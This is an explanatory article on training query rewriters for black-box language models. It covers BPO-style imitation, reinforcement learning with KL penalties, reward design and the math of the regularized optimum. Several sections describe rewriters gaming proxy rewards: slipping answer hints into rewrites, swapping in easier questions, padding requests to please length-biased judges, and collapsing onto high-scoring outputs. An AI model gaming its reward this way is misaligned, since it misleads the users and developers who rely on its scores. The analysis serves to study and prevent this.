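# Learned rewriting of user queries for black-box language models: what the training rewards and what it cannot fix

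## What a learned rewriter is and why wording changes answers

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a vast body of writing. When it answers a question, the quality of the answer depends partly on how the user worded the question. A learned rewriter is a second language model, often a smaller one, that rewords the user's query before passing it to the first.

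In these systems, the target model (the one that answers) is a black box. The people training the rewriter can send text to the target model and read its output, but they cannot inspect or change its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or compute gradients (which show how to adjust those numbers to improve the output). All the learning therefore has to happen in the rewriter.

### One query from start to finish

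*Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" to show how a strong model can get a simple-looking question wrong. She was born in August, the eighth month, so the answer is yes. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, might still reply that August is an odd month. When it explained its reasoning, it sometimes interpreted "even month" as a month with an even number of days, and August has 31.

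Now put a rewriter in the way. The user's question is the original query, x. The rewriter, π, turns it into a rewrite, x′, which might be: "Counting January as 1 and December as 12, is the number of Mother Teresa's birth month even?" The target model M receives x′ and returns an answer y, with luck "Yes, August is month 8." During training, a scorer then computes a number from the answer, the reward R. Here R could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In symbols:

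x′ ~ π(· | x),  y ~ M(· | x′),  reward = R(x, y)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", since both models usually pick their words with some randomness. The reward compares the answer with x, the user's original question, and does not use x′. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Capability and Robustness of Large Language Models*, score answers this way because a rewrite that strays off topic tends to produce an answer that no longer fits the original query, and so receives a lower score. The scorer is not used after training, so the user receives y without a score.

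### Why anyone rewrites the input

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* that outsiders have no access to the parameters of most popular models, so they can't train those models to handle vague questions better and can only change the input. They also observe that people ask questions because they lack knowledge, and that the same lack makes them ask badly. A patient who has never heard that there are two main types of diabetes will not say which one they mean.

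Real queries are short. *PromptPrint* (2026), a study of identifying people by how they write prompts, drew 20,680 prompts from WildChat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their median length was 98 characters and their mean was 187. The Mother Teresa question has 40. A short query can still be clear, as a request for the capital of France is, so these figures show only that the target often receives little text.

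None of this would matter much if models saw through the wording to the request. They do so only some of the time.

### How much the wording matters

The broadest recent measurement is by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They had one model reword test questions, kept only the versions that other models judged equivalent in meaning, and tested more than twenty models on them. Human annotators agreed with the equivalence judgments on 97 to 98 percent of the pairs they checked. A question is brittle for a model if the model answers it correctly in some wordings but not others.

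For the median model, 55 percent of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 37 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The share was between 20 and 24 percent on two mathematics tests and a test of calling software tools. It was only 6 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, mostly because the models failed those questions whatever the wording.

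Models can also give different answers to the same wording, so some of the variation between wordings could be noise. Faghih and colleagues tested this with four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, correctness differed more often between answers to two different wordings than between two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, correctness on TruthfulQA differed in 6.6 percent of repeats and 17.2 percent of rewordings.

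A rewriter that changes only the wording of a question can raise accuracy no further than the best available wording allows. *Same Question, Different Answers*, an earlier paper by the same group (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports how much room this leaves for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. The model answered 38.3 percent of questions correctly as originally worded and 37.4 percent on average across the paraphrases. It answered 49.2 percent correctly under at least one wording, but only 25.0 percent under all of them. A rewriter that picked a faithful paraphrase at random would therefore gain nothing, while one that always found a wording that works would gain about eleven points.

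The upper figure is inflated, though, because "right under at least one wording" includes lucky guesses. On a four-option test, ten independent blind guesses would include the correct letter about 94 percent of the time. Luck plays a smaller part in SimpleQA, which has open-ended questions rather than answer options.

Rewording also turns some right answers wrong. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on an average of 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K as originally worded. It solved 99.2 percent under at least one wording and 38.2 percent under every wording. Whenever a model scored above 60 percent on the original wording, more problems went from right to wrong under some rewording than from wrong to right.

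This result is less damaging to rewriters than it sounds, and is best read as a warning about careless rewording. A model already at 93 percent has less than seven points to gain, one failure in twenty is enough to count as a loss, and no sensible rewriter would pick some of the rewordings, such as an arithmetic problem recast for an artist arranging a bookshelf display. Some rewordings may also have changed the answer. A language model judged that each one kept it, but Thakur and colleagues did not measure how well the pipeline's verdicts match human ones. In the showcase example, Phi-4 correctly adds up the thickness of four books, but replies that it lacks the information when the problem is reworded as a string of smaller questions. The paper prints only part of that rewording, and the printed part contains none of the measurements, so the reply may have been correct.

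*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models appear so sensitive to prompts because of how their answers are scored. Under rigid automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a science exam ranged from 25 to 90 percent across twelve prompt templates. When a judge model scored the answers for meaning, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.005. This is a serious objection to older reports of large variation. However, the study varied the template around the question (the instructions and answer format) but not the question's own wording, and its headline figures are averages over whole tests. When human annotators scored a smaller sample, 73 percent of questions got the same verdict under all twelve templates, while the verdict changed for about a quarter.

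The two sets of findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Rewording changes individual answers much more than average scores, which stay fairly steady because gains and losses cancel.

### A new wording for each query, or one for the whole task

That difference between averages and individual answers separates two kinds of rewriting. Task-level rewriting improves a standing instruction, such as "Answer the question", once and uses it for every later query, so developers can test it before anyone relies on it. Per-query rewriting produces a new x′ for each query x. *PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024), which presents a task-level system, uses δ(·) for a rewriting function that ignores the user's input and δ(· | x) for one that depends on it.

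Per-query rewriting requires an extra model call for each question, and usually nobody checks the rewrite before the target model answers it. But it can fix a problem specific to one question, for example by explaining what "even month" means. A standing instruction could do this only if its writer had anticipated the phrase. Most of the learned rewriters in the following sections work per query.

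### Asking for a rephrase, and training for one

The simplest per-query rewriter needs no training. In the one-step version of Rephrase and Respond, a single prompt has the model rephrase and expand the question, then answer it. In the two-step version, one model rephrases the question, and the same or another model answers it using both the original and the rephrasing.

Deng and colleagues reported large gains for GPT-4 with the one-step prompt on two tasks. Its accuracy rose from 58.10 percent, not far above chance, to 83.96 percent on questions about even birth months, and from 21.36 to 86.82 percent on joining the last letters of four names. On a commonsense test whose questions were already clearly worded, the gain was about one point. They attribute the large gains to the removal of ambiguity. This is plausible for the months but less so for the letters, since a request to take the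 last letter of each name leaves little to misread. The word "expand" in the prompt more likely led GPT-4 to spell out the steps before answering.

Later evidence is more mixed. Faghih and colleagues, in the paper with the GPT-4.1 figures, had seven models paraphrase SimpleQA questions several times before answering. Correct answers rose for six of the seven and fell for GPT-4o. Wrong answers often rose much further, because the models stopped declining to answer:

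| Model | Correct, before → after (%) | Wrong, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 |

Whether GPT-3.5-turbo improved depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Its score rises by three points if only correct answers count, but a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong answer is much worse off.

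A trained rewriter learns from feedback how to reword questions, instead of taking its approach from a one-line request for a clearer question. Chen and colleagues tested the same Llama-3-8B model as a rewriter before and after training, with Mistral-7B answering medical questions. The score for covering the required facts was 0.437 on the original questions. It fell to 0.418 when the untrained model rewrote them and rose to 0.490 when the trained one did. On the score for contradicting known facts, where lower is better, the original questions got 0.22, the untrained rewrites 0.34 and the trained rewrites 0.26, so even the trained rewriter did a little worse than leaving the question alone. The test set had only 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

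### The training terms in plain words

Supervised fine-tuning trains the rewriter to imitate examples. Someone collects pairs, each a query and a good rewrite of it, and an optimiser adjusts the rewriter's weights to make the good rewrite more probable given the query. Wang and colleagues begin this way, with a small Google model and the pairs assembled for an earlier rewriter, Black-Box Prompt Optimization. This stage never runs the target model, M, so it can't reveal whether M responds poorly to a rewrite that looked good to whoever made the pairs.

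Reinforcement learning trains the rewriter to get higher-scoring answers from M. The rewriter produces a rewrite, M answers it, the scorer computes R, and the algorithm makes high-scoring rewrites more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This requires a way to score answers, but nobody has to know beforehand what a good rewrite looks like. The algorithm doesn't need access to M's weights, so M can be a black box.

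The reward is whatever number the designers chose. It may be close to what they want, as when a program checks an arithmetic result, but it is often a proxy reward, such as a judge model's rating of how helpful the answer sounds.

Pushed hard enough towards any number, a rewriter may find strange ways to raise it, and early systems such as RLPrompt often ended up with unreadable text. The usual brake is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler. Wang and colleagues maximise

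E[ R(x, y) − β · D_KL( π(x′ | x) ‖ π_ref(x′ | x) ) ]

where E is the average over training queries and the texts the models produce, π_ref is a frozen copy of the rewriter as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the brake. D_KL is the average, over rewrites that π produces, of the logarithm of π(x′ | x) divided by π_ref(x′ | x). Suppose training has made some rewrite twenty times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.1 that rewrite contributes a cost of 0.3, and it had better bring in enough extra reward to cover it. Gibberish was vanishingly improbable under π_ref and becomes very expensive. The penalty compares probabilities, however, and has no term for meaning. A fluent rewrite that asks a slightly different question may cost almost nothing.

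### Where a gain might come from

If training raises the average reward, that alone does not show what the rewriter has learned, because at least four different things could have raised the score on the Mother Teresa question.

A rewrite may raise the score for several reasons. It may make the question clearer, for example by explaining "even month", which would help any competent reader. It may also supply most of the answer, such as "Mother Teresa was born in August, the eighth month. Is eight even?", so that the target only has to say whether eight is even. The rewrite may use wording that helps the target M but not other models. Or the gain may come from a flaw in the scoring. If a judge model assigns the reward and tends to score long answers higher, adding "explain in detail" can raise the reward while the answer about August stays wrong.

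## Learning from example rewrites

People rarely write better versions of their own queries, so anyone training a rewriter by imitation has to produce the examples first. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO; Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method for doing this.

### From a better answer back to a better query

The method starts from public collections that developers already use to train chatbots. Each entry holds a query, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Cheng and colleagues sampled 15,000 entries from four such collections. People had chosen between the answers in three of them, and GPT-4 had in the fourth. From that fourth collection, the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4's answer beat that of an older OpenAI model.

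They gave each entry to ChatGPT and told it to compare the two answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, then rewrite the query to draw answers like the preferred one. If the preferred answer to a history question gave dates and causes and the rejected one gave neither, the new query might ask for both. They also told ChatGPT to keep everything in the original query, to avoid adding detailed constraints taken from the good answer, and not to answer the query. These precautions were sensible because a model that can see a good answer can easily copy parts of it into the question.

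Filtering for quality, variety and correct format left 14,395 pairs. On these the researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log P(x′ₜ | x, x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁)

Here x′ₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of ChatGPT's rewrite of the query x, and N is the number of tokens in that rewrite. The loss weights every token equally, and lowering it makes this rewrite more probable.

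In use, the trained rewriter receives only the query, without either of the answers. It rewrote "Tell Me About Harry Potter" as a request for "a detailed overview of the Harry Potter franchise", covering the origins, the main characters, the magical world and the themes. The user specified none of this. The rewriter added it based on what it had learned people tend to like in an answer, which may not be what this user wants.

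### What BPO gained, and where

Cheng and colleagues report a 22 percent increase in win rate for ChatGPT (the model GPT-3.5-turbo) and 10 percent for GPT-4. To get these figures, they had GPT-4 compare the target's answer to the rewrite with its answer to the original query. They then subtracted the percentage of losses from the percentage of wins and averaged the result over four test sets:

| Test set | Queries | GPT-3.5-turbo, wins minus losses | GPT-4, wins minus losses |
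|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Eval | 80 | +28.7 | +6.3 |
| Self-Instruct Eval | 252 | +13.1 | +2.0 |
| Dolly Eval | 200 | +26.0 | +28.0 |
| BPO-test Eval | 200 | +20.0 | +4.0 |
| Average | | +22.0 | +10.1 |

GPT-3.5-turbo improves on every set. Most of GPT-4's gain comes from Dolly Eval, and on sets of this size the differences of two to six points on the other three could easily be chance. Anthropic's Claude, used as a second judge, gave similar averages (19.3 and 9.2), and GPT-4's gains were again uneven in the same way.

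Most of the improvement seems to have come from comparing answers. When ChatGPT rewrote the test queries without seeing any answers, the average gain for GPT-3.5-turbo was only 4.6 points, and on Self-Instruct Eval the rewrites lost more often than they won. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on ChatGPT's rewrites did better than ChatGPT itself, presumably because ChatGPT had seen both answers when it wrote the training examples.

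The rewriter mostly learned to add requests for explanations, examples and fuller coverage. The GPT-4 judge was told to consider depth and level of detail, among other things, but to ignore length. Some of the 22 points may therefore reflect a match between these requests and the judge's criteria.

The errors that Cheng and colleagues report fit this interpretation. Their rewriter changed a request for "a short essay on the WW2" into a request for a detailed one. They attribute this to poor training data, because annotators had preferred an answer that ignored a limit set in the query. The rewriter also changed a request to discuss "a given topic" into one about the future of artificial intelligence, and it dropped a passage about dolphins from which the user wanted five facts. In summarising tasks, it tended to change the passage as well as the instruction, because the training data contained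 few long inputs.

They also fed rewrites back through the rewriter five times. The rewrites' advantage over the original queries grew for four rounds and fell in the fifth. By the fifth round, a short question about Alan Turing and the Enigma code in their example had become a paragraph that confusingly asked about events in which the code stayed unbroken "and the Holocaust could have been prevented".

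### A recipe without the target

The target model never answers a rewrite in this recipe. The preferred and rejected answers came from various models, which Cheng and colleagues consider a strength because the rewriter learns what makes a good query in general, so one rewriter can work with any target model. Their rewriter raised the average score of every model they tested.

Wang and colleagues see the same fact as a weakness. They argue that this kind of training makes rewriting "independent of the response model", so a rewrite that helps one target may do nothing for another. When they trained a smaller rewriter on the BPO pairs alone, two open models of the time scored slightly lower with its rewrites than with no rewriting, though the difference was smaller than the margin of error. *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (2025) tested the released BPO rewriter with a small target, Llama-3.2-3B.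 The model's accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K was 6.29 percent lower with BPO's rewrites than with its own.

Larger target models also gained little. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the released rewriter to instructions for DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both much stronger than the models of 2023. Across four tasks and two models, five scores rose and three fell, all by less than one point. The tasks were classifying, summarising and simplifying texts, which leave less room for extra detail than the open-ended questions on which BPO did best. Even so, the newer results give little reason to expect current models to show anything like the 22-point gain of 2023.

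Other designers have used different sources for their pairs. *CPR* (2025), which aims to reduce made-up answers, took 2,114 pairs of badly formed and clearer questions from an existing dataset, and added Wikipedia text and 10,000 pairs of keywords and short descriptions. *PromptEnhancer* (2025), a rewriter for image generators, built 485,119 examples from pictures. A captioning model wrote short descriptions of the pictures to stand in for what users type, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each description into several richer prompts, and people helped to pick the best.

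### Letting the target's output choose the examples

Supervised training can take the target model into account by running candidate rewrites through it and keeping the one that works best. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this for a task in which Google's PaLM 2 had to finish an email, a book review or a Reddit comment in its author's own voice. The original prompt contained the opening of the new text, some of the author's earlier writing, a summary of that writing, a list of keywords and a description of the author's style. The rewriter, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, could change the last three parts.

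To make examples, the researchers shuffled the items in each of the prompt's three parts and cut up to half of them from the end. Four versions of each part gave 64 combinations, or 65 prompts including the original. PaLM 2 wrote a text from each prompt. The researchers scored each text by BLEU, which measures how many word sequences it shares with what the author wrote, and used the prompt with the highest-scoring text as the example to imitate.

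These examples were very good. On book reviews the best variants averaged a BLEU of 15.72, against 5.00 for the original prompts. The rewriter that imitated them got 5.14:

| Prompt given to PaLM 2 | Emails | Book reviews | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.59 | 5.00 | 13.13 |
| Rewriter, supervised only | 9.87 | 5.14 | 13.22 |
| Rewriter, reinforcement learning only | 8.62 | 3.53 | 9.62 |
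| Rewriter, supervised then reinforcement learning | 13.18 | 13.07 | 20.59 |
| Best result from deleting whole parts by hand | 10.38 | 12.09 | 16.03 |

The supervised rewriter made few changes, and almost all of them only copied, reordered or deleted items. Li and colleagues explain that the keywords in the highest-scoring prompt often scored well because they happened to match the text the author was about to write. The rewriter doesn't receive that text, so it can't predict which keywords to keep. Many variants also scored about the same, so the order of items in the highest-scoring one was largely arbitrary. BPO has a milder form of the first problem, because ChatGPT was given two answers when it wrote the example rewrites and the trained rewriter gets neither.

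Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage changed the rewriter's behaviour a good deal. The rewriter now removed the summary entirely, repeated important keywords, put them in the order they would probably appear in the text, and added new ones, such as "adventure" for a review of a fantasy novel. About half the words in its rewrites were new, but that was only two or three words per prompt. Some of these changes are more guesses about what the author will write than clarifications of what the author wants.

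Deleting the summary and the style description by hand, while leaving the keywords unchanged, recovered much of the gain on book reviews. It raised BLEU from 5.00 to 12.09, compared with 13.07 for the trained rewriter. The supervised examples could not have taught the rewriter to delete whole parts, because the shuffled variants never lost more than half of any part. For emails, the rewriter replaced nearly every style description with the same odd sentence, "the author is thorough, and they make the changes they have". Emails were the longest texts in the study, and the word "thorough" probably led PaLM 2 to write more. When the researchers pasted that sentence into the prompts by hand and dropped the summary, BLEU reached 12.14. In both cases, reinforcement learning produced a rule for the whole task that people could then apply by hand. On Reddit, the deletions recovered less than half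 of the gain, so choices made for each prompt seem to have mattered more there.

### Why imitation slides into copying

A recent machine translation experiment isolates the problem better. In *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reword sentences before a fixed model translated them. For the supervised version, they generated several rewrites of each sentence, scored the resulting translations, and used the best rewrite as the training example, or the original sentence if no rewrite scored higher. They trained a second version by reinforcement learning, with the same score as the reward.

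With Google's Gemma 3 27B as the translator, the supervised rewriter returned the sentence unchanged 89.74 percent of the time, although only 10.10 percent of its training examples were unchanged. The version trained by reinforcement learning returned it unchanged 6.33 percent of the time. On xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the original sentences scored 49.22, the supervised rewrites 48.41 and the reinforcement-learning rewrites 50.04. The gain from reinforcement learning is modest, and Lyu and colleagues had no human raters to confirm it, but the ranking was the same with a second translator.

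They attribute this to the loss, which is the same one BPO used. Most useful rewrites change only a few words. If the best rewrite of a thirty-token sentence changes two tokens, a model that copies the sentence predicts the other twenty-eight correctly, and the loss gives no extra weight to the two that matter. Removing the unchanged examples from the training data made the results worse. BPO probably avoided this problem because ChatGPT's rewrites tend to add whole clauses, which copying can't reproduce.

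Imitation has a limit that better examples cannot remove. Even when the target model's output determines which rewrite to imitate, the loss measures only how closely the rewriter matches that text. Training does not take into account how the target answers the rewriter's own rewrites, so a one-word error that ruins the answer may raise the loss no more than a harmless synonym does.

### What later systems kept

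Reinforcement learning does give the rewriter that feedback, but it failed when Li and colleagues used it alone. The untrained T5 had so many possible outputs to search that it produced strings of meaningless tokens, and its scores fell below those of the original prompts. The supervised stage had barely improved the prompts, but it gave reinforcement learning a workable starting point. The supervised examples didn't need to be especially good, since choosing the best of 4 variants instead of 65 made no significant difference to the final scores.

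Many later systems also use supervised training as a warm start for reinforcement learning. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) shows the reason most clearly. Its small model has to issue commands to a search engine in a fixed format, and before supervised training it gets the format wrong so often that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warm up their rewriter on 6,144 pairs written by DeepSeek-R1 and curated by hand. *QueryAligner* likewise combines supervised learning on "reverse-engineered" data with reinforcement learning.

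The warm start is no longer always necessary, because some small models can already follow an instruction to rewrite a query. Lyu and colleagues began reinforcement learning from such a model with only a prompt. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) did the same with a 4-billion-parameter model that reworded queries for search engines. On one collection of documents, the model's rewrites before training scored slightly lower than the raw queries (73.53 against 73.84 on a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality), and reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 82.10.

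## What the reward measures and what maximising it produces

What a rewriter learns from reinforcement learning depends heavily on the choice of score, and designers have chosen quite differently.

### Known answers, judges and safety checks

The simplest reward compares the target's answer with a known correct one. *Rewrite What Matters* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a rewriter for questions in many languages. The rewriter can translate all or part of a question, then lay out its conditions more clearly, then resolve vague references. The target, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, answers the rewritten question, and the rewriter earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On school arithmetic problems in eleven languages, the target solved 65.2 percent of the original questions, 68.7 percent when a fixed rewriting rule translated them all, and 73.9 percent with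 the trained rewriter.

The rewriter is instructed to keep every fact and not to solve the problem, but the reward measures neither. A rewrite that includes half the solution earns the full point if the final answer is right, so some designers subtract a penalty for leaking the answer.

Most everyday requests, such as those for advice or an essay, have no single correct answer to check a response against. Designers therefore use a proxy reward, which comes either from a judge model that grades answers by written instructions or from a reward model that has learned to score answers from people's choices between them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, warn that a reward model fits human feedback only imperfectly, and that a language model trained against it can exploit its mistakes.

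Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026), in *TAPR*, had two judge models score both the target's answer and the rewritten prompt, and gave the two parts equal weight in the reward. The judges marked the prompt from 0 to 5 for keeping the original meaning and following common advice on prompt writing. Most of the rewriting was task-level, turning a bare "Answer the question." into a fuller instruction. On a set of factual questions, the target's accuracy was 56.3 percent with the bare instruction, 48.8 percent with an untrained rewriter's version and 59.2 percent with the trained rewriter's. GPT-4o-mini judged this test and was also one of the two training judges, so the test was not fully independent of the reward. That probably matters little, since the judge had a reference answer and the researchers found only one wrong verdict in a hundred.

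A safety classifier labels an answer safe or unsafe, and its probability for "safe" can be used as a reward. It can't be the only reward, because a refusal also counts as safe, so a rewriter trained on it alone could get the maximum reward by making every query unanswerable.

Similarity rewards have a comparable weakness. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) describes a model that learns to shorten long prompts. Its reward combines the amount of text saved with BERTScore, which measures how close the output from the shortened prompt is in meaning to the original output. This suits compression, which aims to leave the output unchanged, but a rewrite that corrected a mistake in the original output would score lower on similarity. A reward for similarity between the rewrite and the original query would be highest for an exact copy, so it is useful only when balanced against another objective.

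### Mixing rewards

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment company Vanguard, describes a rewriter whose output goes to a search engine. Its reward is one of the more elaborate mixtures. One part measures how high passages containing a known answer rank in the search results. The other is a judge's marks on four criteria drawn from experts' explanations of why some rewrites were better than others. The criterion with the most weight is whether the rewrite keeps the information need of the original question.

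They multiply the search part by a factor that falls when a rewrite drops words from the question:

γ = 0.4 + 0.6 · min(1, (0.5·I + 0.5·E) / 0.8)

Here I is the share of the question's content words that survive in the rewrite, and E is the share of its names, numbers and dates. A rewrite that keeps 80 percent of both gets the full search reward, and one that keeps none still gets 40 percent of it. The check takes little compute, but it is literal. Replacing "Mother Teresa" with "the founder of the Missionaries of Charity" counts as losing a name, while dropping the word "not" may leave the reward unchanged.

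The make-up of the reward affected the results. On about 9,000 test questions, searching with the original question returned a passage containing the answer in the top three results 71.91 percent of the time. A rewriter trained on a hit-or-miss reward reached 67.96 percent, about the same as prompting a model for rewrites without training it. Training on only the search part of the reward gave 71.94 percent, and adding the experts' criteria raised this to between 73.62 and 74.00 percent, depending on how much weight the criteria received.

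Bansal and colleagues had two other models grade the final answers, to check that the rewriter had not merely learned to get high scores from its judge. Adding the criteria raised the average grade from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, but it appeared with every weight they tried.

When rewards are added together, a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another, so a rewriter can lose some faithfulness and still score well overall if it gains enough elsewhere. Multiplying the rewards makes that trade harder, though a factor that never falls below 0.4 still allows some of it.

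### Which question the answer has to fit

The reward described in the first section compares the answer with the original query x. If it compared the answer with the rewrite x′, training would teach the rewriter to replace hard questions with easy ones. The rewriter could turn the Mother Teresa question into "In which month was Mother Teresa born?", and the answer "August" would get full reward without answering the user's question.

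Only a reward of the form R(x, y), which scores the answer y against the original question x, penalises a changed question. The rewards of Qi and colleagues have this form automatically, since the known answer belongs to the original question. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) also scores answers against the original question, but its rewriter writes a template for a whole task, with a slot for the question, so the question normally reaches the target model unchanged.

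Even R(x, y) misses some changes to the question. If the question about Mother Teresa were rewritten as "Is eight an even number?", the answer would still be "yes", and a scorer with only the known answer would give the rewrite full marks. Such coincidences are rare when the answer is a number from an arithmetic problem, but common when there are only two options, as in one of the tests Qi and colleagues used, where guessing is right half the time.

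The gap is wider for open-ended requests. If a user asks for a list and the rewrite asks for a list with a paragraph on each item, the longer answer still fits the original request, and a reward model may well score it higher. Scoring against x therefore discourages dropping or replacing parts of the request much more than adding to it. It also cannot account for requirements the user had in mind but didn't write down.

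### The objective and its optimum

The objective from the first section, the average reward minus β times the KL penalty, has an exact solution. Take a single query x, and let r(x′) be the average reward of the target's answers to the rewrite x′:

r(x′) = E[ R(x, y) ], with y ~ M(· | x′)

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the target gets this rewrite right seven times in ten, then r is 0.7. The target affects the solution only through these averages. The rewriter's probabilities for the possible rewrites should then maximise

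J(π) = Σ π(x′ | x) · r(x′) − β · Σ π(x′ | x) · ln[ π(x′ | x) / π_ref(x′ | x) ]

where both sums run over all possible rewrites, and π_ref is the rewriter as it was before reinforcement learning. The standard proof, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives in a few lines, adds the term λ(Σ π(x′ | x) − 1) to make the probabilities sum to 1. It then sets the derivative for each rewrite to zero:

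r(x′) − β · ( ln[ π(x′ | x) / π_ref(x′ | x) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Dividing by β and moving the logarithm to one side shows that ln π(x′ | x) equals ln π_ref(x′ | x) + r(x′)/β plus a constant that is the same for every rewrite. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

π*(x′ | x) = π_ref(x′ | x) · exp( r(x′)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(x′ | x) · exp(r(x′)/β) over all rewrites, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. A rewrite's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(average reward/β).

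Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that nothing else does as well, using the identity

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · D_KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so every other rewriter scores lower.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as an update of beliefs. The starting probabilities are the prior beliefs, the rewards are new evidence, and β determines how much weight the evidence gets. For a rewriter, though, the evidence concerns only which rewrites score well. The formula has no term for whether the target understands the question or whether the rewriter understands the user.

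### Three rewrites of one question

Suppose a rewriter has only three ways to reword some question. One is a faithful clarification. Another adds a phrase that this particular target happens to respond well to. The third slips in a hint at the answer. Invented starting probabilities and average rewards show how the formula treats them:

| Rewrite | Starting probability | Average reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
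|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful clarification | 60% | 0.70 | 57% | 23% |
| Phrase this target likes | 30% | 0.80 | 31% | 31% |
| Hint at the answer | 10% | 0.95 | 12% | 46% |

For β = 0.1, the clarification gets 0.6 · exp(7), or about 658. The phrase gets 0.3 · exp(8), about 894, and the hint gets 0.1 · exp(9.5), about 1,336. Dividing each by their sum, 2,888, gives the last column.

The average reward rises from 0.755 before training to 0.847 at β = 0.1, but the share of faithful clarifications falls from 60 to 23 percent. The higher reward therefore does not mean the training succeeded. At β = 1 the rewriter barely changes, and the average reward rises only to 0.762.

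The penalty does restrain the rewriter at β = 0.1. Giving the hint every time would earn a reward of 0.95 but incur a penalty of 0.1 · ln 10, or about 0.23. The net score of 0.72 is lower than the 0.755 from leaving the rewriter unchanged. The optimal mixture scores 0.797.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the value of β at which two outputs become equally likely. It is the difference between their rewards divided by the difference between the logarithms of their starting probabilities. For the hint and the clarification this is 0.25 / ln 6, or about 0.14. The clarification is more likely than the hint above that value and less likely below it. In this example, all three rewrites have a probability of about one third at that value, so a fairly small change in β changes which kind of rewrite dominates.

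### How strong the brake really is

At β = 0.01 the hint takes nearly all the probability, and the clarification's share is about one in 12 billion. Researchers describe such cases in contradictory ways. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula, with an action's expected payoff in place of r, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs because every output keeps some probability. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a collapsed distribution is often the optimum for this objective. With β at 0.001, a setting they call common, if two outputs start equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Both mathematical claims are correct, but the second is the better guide in practice, because a rewrite with a probability of one in 12 billion will almost never reach a user.

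The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. Bansal and colleagues set β to 0.1 with rewards of at most 1, while Wang and colleagues set it to 0.01 with a quality score that can reach several points. The penalty Wang and colleagues used was therefore much weaker than the tenfold difference in β suggests.

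Singhal and colleagues used no KL penalty. In theory, the best rewriter would then put all its probability on whatever scores highest. But the instructions their 9-billion-parameter model learned to write had not turned into gibberish, because they also helped target models from other companies. On a set of puzzles, the trained model's instructions raised accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 5.5 points for the same model before training. The model could already write well and trained for only 50 steps, which probably kept it close to its original behaviour about as well as a mild penalty would have.

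The formula describes a perfect optimiser with unlimited time. Real training can only reward rewrites that the rewriter produces, and it usually stops long before the optimum. The formula therefore shows which direction training pushes a system, but it is little help in predicting how far that system will go.

The type of reward also affects how much training changes the rewriter's probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues show that outputs with equal rewards keep their starting proportions whatever the value of β. Suppose a right-or-wrong reward replaced the scores in the table, and all three rewrites always led to the correct answer. Their probabilities would then stay at 60, 30 and 10 percent. The hint would gain probability only on questions where the clarification sometimes failed. A reward model, by contrast, may score a correct answer even higher for being longer or more polished, so the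 rewriter can still increase its reward when every answer is correct.

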